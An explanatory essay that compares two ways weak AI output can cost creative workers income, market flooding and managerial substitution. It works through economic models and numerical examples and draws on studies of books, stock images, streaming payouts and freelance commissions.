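# Can weak AI output displace creative workers? Market flooding and managerial substitution compared

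## Two ways creative workers can lose work to weak AI output

Generative AI systems quickly and cheaply produce text, images, music and video from short written prompts. Their output now competes with the work of writers, illustrators, designers, photographers and musicians. In a survey by the Association of Illustrators, almost half of UK illustrators reported losing work to AI, according to Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026). In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026), the economics writer Joseph Politano calculates that creative industries in the United States have lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years. He warns that AI's share of that loss is extremely difficult to prove, in part because media firms say little about their use of it.

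Much of the AI output in circulation is poor. People call it "slop", an old word for waste and animal feed. Li and Banks note in *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) that the Cambridge Dictionary added a sense of the word in June 2025 to cover very low-quality online content, especially content made by AI. It is not obvious why anyone should lose work to such material. Readers who can tell a good novel from a bad one would presumably keep buying good ones, and clients who need a decent drawing would keep hiring people who can draw.

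One way is market flooding, in which the volume of AI output makes human work harder to find. Suppose a novelist publishes detective stories through an online bookshop, and AI tools raise the number of new ones each month from a few hundred to ten thousand. Most of the new books are clumsy and sell only a handful of copies each. But readers look at a screen or two of results before they buy, and her latest book now appears on the ninth screen. Her sales halve, although hardly any readers have compared her book with an AI-generated one and preferred the AI-generated one.

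Creative workers can also lose work when a client or manager decides to use AI instead. Suppose an illustrator draws the pictures for a garden center's newsletter. The owner tries an image generator, gets a passable tomato plant with slightly odd leaves, and stops calling her, even though he would readily agree that her drawings were better.

### Market flooding and managerial substitution

The novelist's case is an example of market flooding, in which so many cheap works enter the market that human works lose sales, visibility or income, even if each new work is worse. The illustrator's case is managerial substitution, which happens when an employer or client decides to use AI in place of a person. Displacement means losing jobs, commissions, sales or pay because of AI, by either route.

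Market flooding and managerial substitution differ in who causes the loss. In market flooding, many sellers each add a few titles, the bookshop's ranking software has more titles to sort, and readers buy what they come across. None of them decides against the novelist or needs to know that she exists. She keeps her profession and her readers' good opinion but loses sales and visibility, and she may never be able to trace why. In managerial substitution, the illustrator loses a particular commission because one person stopped paying for it, and she could in principle contest the decision with him.

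Managerial substitution can be the decision of a fellow creative worker as well as an executive in a large firm. *Dream machine* (2026), a study of AI in the creative economy, describes creative workers who use AI for "someone else's job", as when a writer generates the layout that a designer would once have made. They tend to regard this as augmentation because it makes their own work easier, but for the designer it is substitution. The study also warns that the peripheral tasks people hand to AI are often the ones on which junior staff used to learn the craft, so the loss can fall on people who have not yet been hired.

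Using AI does not always displace someone. Substitution displaces a worker only if a person would otherwise have had the work. The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow gives a harmless case in a December 2025 lecture, *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*, on his blog Pluralistic. A group of friends play Dungeons & Dragons over Zoom and have an image generator illustrate each session, errors and all. They would never have hired an illustrator, so no illustrator lost work. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) cites a study by Erickson of firms that used AI in creative production. Erickson found that roles and skills changed and that the human contribution became harder to see, but did not find that AI replaced the workers.

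### Three senses of "not good"

People who call AI output bad may mean that it shows poor craft, like a cliché-ridden paragraph or a hand with the wrong anatomy, as judged by someone trained in the form. They may mean that it has low appeal, so audiences don't enjoy or choose it. Or they may mean that it is a poor fit for a buyer's purpose, such as filling a banner by Friday or giving a jeweler a model to cast from.

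AI output can easily be weak in one sense but not another, because so much of it looks accomplished at a glance. Kommers et al., in *Why Slop Matters* (2026), list "superficial competence" among the typical features of slop, meaning that the surface would have taken skill to produce without AI but has little craft or intent beneath it. The other features they list are that each item takes very little effort and that more can easily be made.

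General readers can prefer AI prose that expert readers judge worse than human prose. In an experiment reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), graduates of leading American creative-writing programs and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Readers then saw unlabeled pairs, one human passage and one AI passage, and picked the better written. When the models worked from prompts alone, 28 readers with the same graduate training strongly preferred the human passages (odds ratio 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers favor the human), while 516 college-educated general readers modestly preferred the AI passages (odds ratio 1.82). The general readers hardly agreed with one another about individual pairs, so their preference is a tendency across many trials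 and is a poor guide to any one reader's taste.

Expert and non-expert readers judge stories differently partly because they look for different things. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) pooled five earlier datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary and coherence. They trained a separate statistical model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, then grouped readers by the features that most influenced the predictions. One group, mainly non-experts, gave most weight to readability and richness of language. The other, mainly experts, cared more about how a theme developed, how varied the rhetoric was and how the emotion changed. A fluent story with a thin theme can therefore please the larger audience and annoy experts without either group being mistaken.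 The study probably understates what experts respond to, because its features leave out qualities such as allusion and narrative framing.

Li and Banks describe a cruder example in video, an AI-made clip about a ginger cat, betrayed in love, whose paws turn into human fingers. The clip has drawn 186.5 million views. In the Reddit discussions they studied, users complained of merged anatomies and plots that made no sense, though some also found the material entertaining. A view count is weak evidence of appeal, since it partly reflects what a platform's recommendation system showed people, but it does show that a work can take up attention despite visible defects.

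Attractive output can also hide a failure to meet the brief. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety built with Scale Labs, consists of real freelance projects in fields such as graphic design, architecture and animation. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a brief that called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen, which only someone who opened it would have discovered. The benchmark's developers also tried an automated judge, which approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators approved 6.3%. A client in a hurry could plausibly approve flawed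 work too.

Much of the cheap AI output on sale is weak, but that is little evidence of the best that current models can produce, and the quality of AI output can change. When Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon fine-tuned a model by training it further on an author's complete works, expert readers also came to prefer the AI passages, with an odds ratio of 1.87, and the odds ratio among general readers rose to 5.42. On the Remote Labor Index, the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark first appeared. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and developers have released newer models since.

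Price also matters. The Remote Labor Index counts a project as a success only when it is at least as good as the professional's version, but buyers often settle for "good enough" work, which is worse than the human alternative but acceptable for their purpose at the price. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon put the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words at $81, about 0.3% of what the writers in their study would charge for a manuscript of that length. Their figure leaves out the human labor of turning raw text into a publishable novel, which could be considerable. With a possible saving that large, quality may not decide which version buyers choose. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* cites research by Porquet and colleagues on AI copies of artists' styles, which the artists could consider unsuccessful even though the copies could replace their work.

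Market flooding can happen even when the output is bad in all three senses, provided there is enough of it. A clumsy book only needs to attract an occasional buyer or take up a place in a list. Managerial substitution depends on the payer's belief about the output's fit, which may be wrong.

### How creative workers earn their money

Which mechanism can reach a given worker depends largely on how the money arrives.

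Managerial substitution directly affects salaried workers, such as staff designers and in-house copywriters, because their employer can decide to use AI instead. Market flooding affects them only indirectly, if the employer's products stop selling and the employer cuts staff.

Freelancers who work on commission are more exposed to substitution, because clients choose again with every job and can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. Freelancers can also keep the work but be paid less for it. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), which draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, found that when clients have the same AI tools as the workers, the shorter working time becomes the basis for the price. If a design that used to take five hours now takes one, the client may expect to pay for one. Most of the freelancers who used AI also expected it to shrink their market. The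 British illustrators' survey likewise found tighter budgets alongside lost commissions.

A self-published novelist or an independent musician earns royalties, a share of each sale after the shop or platform takes its cut, and has no employer to replace her. Market flooding is the main danger to her, because her income falls when buyers don't find her work or spend their money on something else. An author with a traditional publisher also depends on that publisher to pay her, since an editor has to choose the book before readers can.

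Some platforms, such as Amazon's subscription reading service Kindle Unlimited, charge subscribers a flat fee and pay for books from a shared pool. In its simplest form, pooled payment gives each work a share of the money equal to its share of all use. If the pool is $1 million a month and subscribers read 100 million pages, a novelist whose books account for 100,000 of them earns $1,000. If machine-made books then attract another 25 million pages of reading while the pool stays the same, she earns $800, though subscribers have read as many of her pages as before. Under a royalty she would have lost nothing. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), treat the subscription pool as a place where each new AI-heavy book competes for the same borrows.

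Payment rules also influence how much cheap AI content people make. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays mainly for videos that spread widely, and Li and Banks argue that this gives people a financial incentive to make viral AI content. They add that users who despise slop in their own feeds may find making it appealing when they could be paid for it.

Many creative workers combine several of these incomes. An illustrator may take commissions, sell stock images for a royalty and teach on salary, and AI could affect each differently.

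### Where writers on the subject put the emphasis

Doctorow argues that AI cannot do an illustrator's job, but that "an AI salesman can convince the illustrator's boss" to fire the illustrator anyway. He expanded the argument into a book, *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* (2026). The journalist Brian Merchant, who has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI, also focuses on employers and clients. In *Artists are losing work, wages, and hope*, he writes that companies found AI too unreliable for jobs that demand accuracy and used it for creative work instead. He counts artists, graphic designers and illustrators among the workers most affected. In a 2026 podcast with Jon Bateman, *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy*, he discusses the use of new technology as leverage over workers. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues focus on market flooding. They conclude from a study of self-published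 fiction on Amazon that the scale of AI output alone, whatever the quality, can displace human books. They call this process dilution, and American courts have begun to consider it in copyright cases.

Both mechanisms can operate at once, and each can reinforce the other. When a self-publishing author generates a cover for a machine-written thriller, an illustrator loses a possible commission and the bookshop gains another cheap title. *Dream machine* describes individuals who use AI to match the output of small agencies, which adds to supply and cuts out the specialists they might have hired. Flooding can also encourage substitution, since a magazine that loses readers to free AI articles has a stronger reason to stop paying for illustrations. National job figures don't show which mechanism caused a loss. A designer whose agency now uses an image generator and an editor whose publisher closed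 for lack of sales would each count as one lost job in Politano's total.

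## How market flooding takes sales from better work

Market flooding works through four channels: buyers spread their purchases over more works, good works become harder to find, pooled payments are split among more works, and buyers who can't tell good from bad stop looking or offer less. An author may be well protected against one channel but not another. For example, a crowded search page does little harm to a novelist with devoted readers, but she can still receive less from a subscription fund.

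### Buyers spread over more works

Economists often describe choice among many products with the logit formula. Each work has a weight that stands for its appeal, and so does the option of buying nothing. The chance that a buyer chooses a particular work is:

share of a work = its weight ÷ (weight of buying nothing + sum of the weights of all works)

Suppose a shop sells 100 human works, each with a weight of 1, and buying nothing has a weight of 100. Human works make up 100 of the total weight of 200, so half of all visitors buy one. If the shop adds 1,000 AI works with a weight of 0.1 each, a visitor is ten times as likely to choose any given human work as any given AI work, but the AI works' combined weight is also 100.

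| | Buy a human work | Buy an AI work | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI works arrive | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| After | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Before, if every visitor must buy | 100% | 0% | n/a |
| After, if every visitor must buy | 50% | 50% | n/a |

In the first case, total purchases rise from 50% to 67% of visitors, yet each human work loses a third of its sales. Half of the AI works' buyers would otherwise have bought a human work, and half would have bought nothing. So a growing market is poor evidence that authors are unharmed. If every visitor would have bought something anyway, the market can't grow, and human sales fall by half. This fall in the return to each work as a market fills is called market dilution.

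Very bad output has the same effect only in very large numbers. If each AI work had a weight of 0.01, a thousand of them would lower the human share only from 50% to 48%, and it would take 10,000 to lower it to 33%.

Under the formula, a new work also takes sales from every alternative in proportion to that alternative's share, so a machine-made thriller takes the same fraction of sales from poetry as from other thrillers, which is unrealistic. A refinement called nested logit groups similar works and lets them compete more closely with one another. With that change, authors who write the kind of book AI produces most cheaply would lose more than the table shows, and other authors would lose less.

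Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, study a harsher case, in which AI output attracts no new attention at all. In their model, the attention a topic receives grows with the amount of human work on it, but at a slowing rate. Human and AI creators divide that attention in proportion to their output, adjusted for quality. AI output grows with the stock of human work it learns from, so it shrinks if human creators withdraw. Under certain assumptions the human creators still reach a stable equilibrium, in which none of them would gain by making more or less, but they could all be earning less than they did before AI.

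### Good works become harder to find

The shop example assumes that visitors consider all 1,100 works, which nobody does. Suppose a reader looks at ten titles picked at random from the catalog. Before the AI works arrived, all ten would have been human works. Now ten in every eleven titles are AI works, so the chance that she sees no human work is (10/11)^10, or about 39%.

If she always buys one of the ten, and chooses among them by the same weights as before, human works make up about 37% of sales, compared with 50% if she could consider the whole catalog. When a single human title appears among nine AI titles, she chooses it slightly more than half the time, but often none of the ten is human. Similarly, an editor who has time for 50 manuscripts a month will miss most of the good ones if the pile grows from 100 to 1,100.

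Economists call a market congested when it has so many works that buyers, editors or recommendation systems struggle to find the good ones. Congestion can harm buyers as well as authors, and if it is bad enough, buyers may stop visiting. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, built a model of congestion to interpret data from a stock image library.

Each artist in the model can make one image. She chooses whether to stay out of the library, make the image without AI or make it with AI. The artists with the lowest costs without AI have the highest costs of using it. The library sets a single price for all images. Buyers first decide whether to visit, and they are more likely to do so if the average image suits them and if the library is large, because they value variety. A buyer who visits looks at one image, picked at random, and buys it if she likes it enough.

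An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 1,000 people might visit, and each human image suits 30% of them. In the model, a person's chance of visiting is the chance that a random image suits them plus a bonus for the size of the library. The bonus starts at 10 percentage points and doubles when an equal number of AI images arrives. The number of human images stays the same.

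| Library | Visitors | Total sales | Sales of human images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human images only | 400 | 120 | 120 |
| With AI images that suit 25% of visitors | 475 | 131 | 71 |
| With AI images that suit 4% of visitors | 370 | 63 | 56 |

When the AI images are slightly worse than the human ones, the extra variety attracts visitors and total sales rise, but human artists lose about 40% of their sales. When the AI images are very poor, visitors leave and the market shrinks. Human artists then lose more than half of their sales because so many visitors use their one look on an image they don't want. The AI images make only about seven sales in total, a fraction of what the artists lose.

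The result depends heavily on the assumption that buyers look once and at random. Goldberg and Lam point out that a platform's technology for matching buyers with images affects how bad AI work has to be before the market shrinks. In the library they studied, total sales rose after AI images arrived and sales of non-AI images fell, as in the second row of the table. The model also lets artists leave the market, which would reduce human sales further. In the model, people make images that hardly sell only if making them costs almost nothing, so the very worst output may not be the main danger.

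Marketing researchers Tianxin Zou, Zijun Shi and Yue Wu used an economic model, published in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, to examine how the harm from AI content changes as the tools improve from slop to expert level. According to the University of Florida's *“AI slop” hurts consumers and creators. But high-quality AI could help both*, middling AI content in the model harms both consumers and professionals because it crowds recommendation systems and makes work worth seeing harder to find. As the tools improve further, consumers get better content, and professionals can also gain if they use AI to improve work that is already good and audiences like the result.

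In their account, labels remove much of the harm. Zou reasons that consumers who can identify professional work will choose it. In the image library above, a visitor who could filter out the AI images would be choosing from the original collection again. This works only if buyers notice the label and prefer human work when they see it. Experiments testing this have had mixed results.

### A pooled payment divides more ways

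Amazon puts the total earnings of authors in KDP Select, the program through which their books enter Kindle Unlimited, at $67.0 million for June 2026. Music streaming also pays from a pool. Spotify pays rightsholders from its net subscription and advertising revenue according to their share of the month's streams, not at a set rate per stream.

Pooled payment makes the losses in the shop example worse. If the 1,100 works belonged to a subscription service that divided a fixed fund by share of reading, and the percentages in the table described reading instead of purchases, reading of human works would fall by a third. Human authors' share of the fund would fall by half, because AI works would account for half of all reading. The additional loss would come from people who read AI works but would otherwise have read no book. If AI works also attracted enough new subscribers, the fund would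 grow and might cover the loss.

How much AI music reduces a musician's streaming income depends partly on how the service divides subscribers' payments. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) compares the two common rules. Under the pro-rata rule, which Spotify uses, the service pools the payments and divides them by each artist's share of all plays. Under the user-centric rule, it divides each subscriber's payment among the artists that subscriber played. Suppose two subscribers each pay $10 a month, and one plays a jazz pianist ten times while the other plays 90 AI-generated background tracks. The pianist earns $2 under the pro-rata rule and $10 under the user-centric rule. User-centric payment would protect her from other people's use of AI music, but not from her own listeners playing more of it.

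Pro-rata payment can even reward music that nobody hears. The same paper describes the case of Michael Smith, who uploaded AI-generated songs, used thousands of bot accounts to stream them, and was arrested. It concludes that a pro-rata system can be made to resist this kind of fraud. That would stop people from draining the fund with bots, but AI music that real subscribers play would still take a share of it.

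### Buyers who can't tell good from bad

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how bad goods can drive out good ones. Sellers know whether their car is bad (a "lemon"), but buyers don't. Buyers will therefore only pay a price that reflects the average car, so the owners of good cars keep them.

In his numerical example, the market collapses completely. The quality of the cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so both could gain from the sale of any car. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average quality of those cars is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. If the price falls to 0.75, owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the average quality falls again. The same thing happens at any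 price, so no cars are sold.

A reader of detective stories could be in a similar position. Say she would pay $6 for a good one and $1 for a bad one, but can't tell which is which until she has read it. If 80% of the stories on sale are good, an unknown one is worth $5 to her. If AI output lowers that share to 20%, it is worth $2. An author who needs $4 a copy to keep writing then stops, even if her stories are as good as ever, and average quality falls further. Akerlof explains that sellers have little reason to prevent this because, when buyers judge by the average, the whole group shares most of the gain from good work and most of the loss from bad work.

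The analogy with used cars is imperfect. A car's owner knows how good it is, but authors often don't know how good their book is. Readers can look at reviews and sample pages, although Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues observe that the short previews on book platforms make AI text hard to recognize. Many creative goods, such as stock images and cinema tickets, have uniform prices, so fear of bad work may lead to fewer buyers instead of lower prices. Goldberg and Lam use the lemons comparison for the part of their model where the market shrinks. However, buyers in their model see an image before they pay, so they waste time on bad work but never buy it by mistake.

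### Why readers may gain while authors lose

More new work can also be good for buyers, even when much of it is poor. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, assume that nobody can predict how good a creative work will turn out to be. When creating books becomes cheaper, people write some that they would previously have abandoned, and a few of those turn out to be very good. The average book may be worse, but readers mostly read books near the top in quality.

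In the simplest case, AI doubles the number of new books from 1,000 to 2,000 without changing the spread of quality. The old 100th-best book is as good as the new 200th-best, so the new 100th-best is better than the old one. If average quality falls and the number of books does not rise, readers are worse off at every rank. If the number rises and the average falls, the effect on readers depends on which change is larger.

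Suppose that book quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that 1,000 books appear each month. AI then raises the number to 5,000 and lowers the average to −0.7, with the same spread. The 100th-best book improves slightly, from about 1.28 to 1.35, but the tenth-best gets worse, from 2.33 to 2.18. Readers who read many books in a genre gain, while those who read only the month's biggest successes lose. In their Amazon data, Reimers and Waldfogel found that quality improved below the top 100 new releases in each category but did not change within the top 100.

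The spread in quality among AI books matters as much as the average. If they were all equally mediocre, none would reach the top and readers would gain almost nothing. Adding weak books doesn't make the good ones worse, so the quality of the top books can fall only if good authors stop writing or write worse books.

The logit formula also gives a measure of consumer surplus, the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay. When weights are scaled so that buying nothing has a weight of 1, surplus is proportional to the logarithm of 1 plus the works' total weight. In the shop example, the AI works raise that total from 1 to 2, so surplus rises by 58%, while each human work sells a third less. Reimers and Waldfogel use a nested version of the formula and estimate that readers got 21% more surplus from the books of 2023–2025 than from those of 2020–2022.

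However, this formula can't capture any harm from congestion. It assumes that buyers consider every work without effort, so any additional work, however bad, raises the total. In Goldberg and Lam's model, buyers have to search, so more choice can leave them worse off. Whether flooding benefits readers therefore depends largely on how well shops and platforms help them search. Human authors can lose sales under either approach.

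### What flooding needs, and what can stop it

Work can flood a market only if it takes little time and money to produce and publish. Reimers and Waldfogel quote a company that promises a "fully formatted, human-level book in under 30 minutes". Amazon limits how many books an author may upload in a day. News coverage in 2023 put the limit at three, which would still allow a single account more than a thousand titles a year.

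Market flooding also needs weak filtering. The stock image library that Goldberg and Lam studied uses human reviewers to check every submission for technical quality and originality, and lets buyers filter by whether an image is AI-generated. Filtering varies more across social media platforms. Li and Banks report that Pinterest has introduced tools to filter AI content, while a Facebook executive said the platform treats slop the same way as human work. Facebook's system counts likes and shares as interest, so users who share a ridiculous AI picture to mock it will probably see more pictures like it.

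Buyers have a harder time filtering out AI work when they aren't told which work it is. Amazon requires authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text but does not pass this on to customers. None of the 14,419 self-published books that Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues examined carried any disclosure. Even disclosure may not be enough. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) notes that YouTube does not limit a video's reach or earnings because its maker discloses AI use, and that Spotify does not rank music lower for responsible disclosure. A labeled AI song therefore draws on the same pool of money as an unlabeled one, unless listeners use the label to avoid it.

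Finally, bad books can hide good ones only if readers' attention is limited. Even if readers could examine every title, bad books could still attract a few buyers and take a share of a pooled payment.

Strong ranking can turn readers' limited attention to the human author's advantage. Suppose the reader who looks at ten titles uses a ranking system that is ten times as likely to show her any given human work as any given AI work, which is the ratio of their appeal. The chance that she sees no human work falls from 39% to about 0.1%. If she buys one of the ten, human works make about 89% of sales, compared with 50% if she considered the entire catalog, because she never sees most of the AI works. But the system has to predict which works people will like, and past sales, though a good guide for established authors, are useless for a first book.

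Loyal audiences avoid the problem because they don't need to search. Akerlof lists brand names among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, because a brand gives customers a way to punish a seller who disappoints them. A novelist's name works the same way. If 60% of her sales come from readers who look for her by name, and flooding takes a third of the rest, she loses about 13% of her sales income. Loyalty gives much less protection under pooled payment. New authors have neither loyal readers nor a sales record for ranking systems to use, so flooding is likely to hurt them most.

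## Why an employer may replace people with a worse machine

A client or employer can have good reason to use AI in place of a person while knowing that the AI version is worse.

### The payer's comparison

An employer choosing between a person and a machine can compare what each one's work is worth, minus what it costs. Suppose a magazine editor needs a picture for an article. An illustrator's picture is worth $600 to the magazine and she charges $400, for a net gain of $200. An AI image is worth only $250, because it looks generic and fewer readers will stop at the page, but it costs $5, for a net gain of $245. The editor therefore uses the AI image, even though the illustrator's picture is worth more than twice as much.

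He will switch whenever he loses less in value than he saves in cost:

value of human work − value of AI work < cost of human work − cost of AI work

In this example, the editor gives up $350 of value to save $395, so the AI image can replace the illustrator's without being as good. The same editor may use AI for small pictures and still hire her for the cover. If her cover is worth $3,000 and costs $1,000, and an AI cover is worth $1,200, he gains $2,000 by hiring her and at most $1,200 by using AI.

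For any one picture, the client either hires the illustrator or uses the AI image. He would hire the illustrator if the AI image were worth $204, but not if it were worth $206. When many clients are this close to switching, a small improvement in image generators can shift a lot of work to AI at once. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about machines that easily replace workers, such as self-checkout tills.

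The price of the generator may be only part of the cost of using it. If someone on the magazine's staff spends two hours choosing and repairing the image, at $40 an hour, the net gain falls from $245 to $165, and hiring the illustrator is more profitable again. A manager who treats salaried staff's time as free will leave those hours out. The magazine then uses AI even though it would gain more by hiring the illustrator, and its staff do the extra work.

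### When the manager is wrong

Now suppose the AI image is really worth $100 to the magazine, but the editor believes it is worth $250. He expects a net gain of $245 and gets $95, so each picture he switches to AI leaves the magazine $105 worse off.

The editor will change his mind only if he notices the loss, and the $395 he saves is much easier to see than the $500 of value he gives up. The saving appears in the next month's accounts, but the loss comes from readers who skip an article or let a subscription lapse, which they also do for many other reasons. He could run AI pictures in half the articles and compare the results, but few editors would go to that trouble over a $400 illustration.

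An employer who regrets replacing workers also needs to be able to rehire them. In his December 2025 lecture on Pluralistic, Doctorow predicts that companies will be unable to find and rehire most of the people they have replaced. Some employers do discover that replacing workers was a mistake. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, Doctorow's 2026 book lists several firms that replaced workers with chatbots or robots, with disastrous results.

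A manager can also make the opposite mistake and pay for human work when weaker work would have satisfied him. If a sales pitch for AI leads him to correct this mistake, the illustrator still loses the commission.

### When the threat is enough

In the earlier case where the AI image really is worth $250, the illustrator can keep the commission by lowering her fee to $350. Hiring her then leaves the editor with $250, slightly more than the $245 he would get from AI, but she earns $50 less.

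She could keep the job at any fee below $355. If she could earn $300 on other work in the same time, any fee between $300 and $355 would benefit both her and the editor, and the exact fee would depend on how well each of them bargains. If she can't work for less than $380, she loses the job. Better AI lowers the most she can charge, so once the AI image is worth $400, her fee has to be below $205.

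An editor may get an illustrator to accept a lower fee without ever having tried an image generator, as long as she believes he would use one. Doctorow (2025), in *AI psychosis and the warped mirror*, argues that since the days of the steam loom, bosses have hyped new technologies to frighten workers into accepting lower wages. A count of jobs or commissions would miss this kind of displacement, because the illustrator still has her work. Fee records would show it, but tight budgets or a weak economy could also push fees down.

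### So-so technology

When the editor replaces the illustrator, he gains $45 and she loses a $400 commission. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for automation like this, which replaces workers while raising productivity only a little. They consider it a greater threat to jobs and wages than brilliant technology.

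Their argument concerns the wage bill, the total that employers pay for labor, which equals the value of output multiplied by labor's share of it. Automation affects it in two opposing ways. Machines take over tasks that people used to do, which lowers labor's share. But cheaper production raises output, which increases demand for labor in the tasks that people still do.

Suppose an industry produces $100 million of output and pays 60% of that to workers, so the wage bill is $60 million. New machines then take over enough tasks to lower labor's share to 50%.

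| Rise in output | Output | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (so-so technology) | $101 million | $50.5 million |
| 20% | $120 million | $60 million |
| 30% (brilliant technology) | $130 million | $65 million |

The same tasks move to machines in every row. Workers as a group gain only if the machines are so much better or cheaper that output rises by more than a fifth.

Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that the gain is likely to be modest when the replaced workers were low-paid and the machine is only marginally better than them. Doctorow describes illustrators as among the worst-paid and least secure workers, so replacing them saves little and leaves little extra money to pay for other work.

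An AI project can displace workers without measurably raising profits. A firm could drop dozens of freelancers at a gain of $45 a picture without a visible difference in its accounts. Doctorow's book cites a finding from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) that 95% of commercial AI deployments had no measurable effect on profits. He treats that as evidence of failure, but some of those deployments may still have displaced workers.

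The theory allows for recovery, because new technology can also create new tasks for people. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that, in the United States over the three decades before their study, automation sped up while the creation of new tasks slowed. Their data predate generative AI, and the strongest displacement was in manufacturing, so their findings are poor evidence of how image generators affect illustrators.

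So-so automation may do further harm when it takes over junior work. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models careers in which people must do junior tasks before they can do senior ones. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 a year in the first half of her career and $60,000 in the second. In the model, a machine that does junior tasks 10% more cheaply lowers junior pay to $36,000 and raises senior pay to about $64,400. Her lifetime total hardly changes, but more of it comes later, when it is worth less to her. Fewer people therefore start such careers, experienced workers become scarcer, and in the long run the economy produces less. If the machine saves enough, the gain in productivity outweighs this loss.

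People who are already senior when the machine arrives benefit, because they get the higher senior pay without having worked for the lower junior pay. An art director may therefore have good reason to welcome a tool that closes off the career path that led to her own job. When Asriyan and colleagues tested the model on American data about robots, they found that industries where robots mostly took over junior tasks lost more jobs and had aging workforces. The same could happen at an animation studio or publisher with a career ladder, but the model fits a self-employed novelist badly.

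### Doctorow's salesman

Doctorow traces the replacement of workers to what AI companies promise their investors. As he describes the promise, AI will do a person's job, the boss will fire that person and keep half of the salary, and the AI company will get the other half. His example is a hospital that fires nine in ten of its radiologists, saves $20 million a year and pays $10 million of that for AI.

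Washington Monthly's *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI* (2026) describes how Doctorow's book explains a bank's claim that AI will be worth $16 trillion. The calculation multiplies the 32,000 radiologists in the United States by their average salary of $360,000 and assumes that bosses would pay 80% of that total for AI to do the same work, which gives $9.2 billion. Doing the same for every industry gives the $16 trillion. Doctorow thinks AI can't do these jobs, so AI companies have to convince bosses that it can.

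The radiologists who keep their jobs would check the AI's diagnoses at the machine's pace. Doctorow calls someone in this position a "reverse centaur", a person who has to help a machine. An ordinary centaur is a person helped by a machine, such as a driver whose car warns her when she drifts out of her lane. Doctorow expects the checking to fail because people are bad at staying alert for rare errors. He also thinks employers keep the checker partly to take the blame, as an "accountability sink", a term he borrows from the writer Dan Davies.

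Doctorow's example from creative work is a summer reading list that the publisher Hearst sent to newspapers across the United States, which recommended books that did not exist. In *AI "journalists" prove that media bosses don't give a shit*, a March 2026 post, he recounts how people online first mocked Marco Buscaglia, the freelancer named on the list. The journalist Jason Koebler then found that Buscaglia had been given most of a 64-page supplement to write alone, a job that would normally have occupied dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. The case suggests that managers may also fail to notice their own mistakes because, when one worker takes the blame for a bad result, they can conclude that they hired a careless person.

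### Do creative wages matter to AI companies?

Doctorow argues that AI companies have almost nothing to gain financially from replacing artists. He says that if image generators put every commercial illustrator out of work, the savings would be undetectable next to the cost of building and running the generators. In *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"* (2026), he extends the claim to all creative workers, whose combined wages "round to zero" beside what AI companies must earn to repay their investors. He concludes that AI art is mainly an advertisement that impresses the public and leads the bosses of better-paid workers to wonder who else they could replace.

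He may be right about where AI companies hope to make their money, but that doesn't protect illustrators. The companies have already paid to develop the image generators, and each new picture costs very little to make. The editor saves $395 even if investors never get their money back.

The illustrator might not get her work back even if the AI boom ended. Doctorow expects most of the large models to disappear in a crash because they cost too much to run. But in the example, the price of an AI image would have to rise from $5 to more than $50 before the editor did better by hiring her. Doctorow also expects free models that run on ordinary computers to survive. The uses he lists for them are mostly tasks such as transcription and retouching photographs, but people can already run image generators on their own computers.

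### Buyers who are content with the output

The salesman's influence explains why the editor thinks a $100 picture is worth $250, but not why the editor who values the picture correctly still prefers it, or why the garden center owner who tried an image generator by himself was satisfied.

In his March 2026 post, Doctorow gives a different explanation for some content buyers. He writes that companies give work to AI when they never cared about doing it well. Before chatbots, for example, companies used overseas call centers whose staff had to follow scripts that rarely solved anyone's problem. He thinks media owners see news the same way and want readers to get used to worse work. In *AI "Art" and Uncanniness*, Doctorow (2024) also points to market power, arguing that bosses calculate they can sell whatever the AI makes and pay less for it than for a human artist's work.

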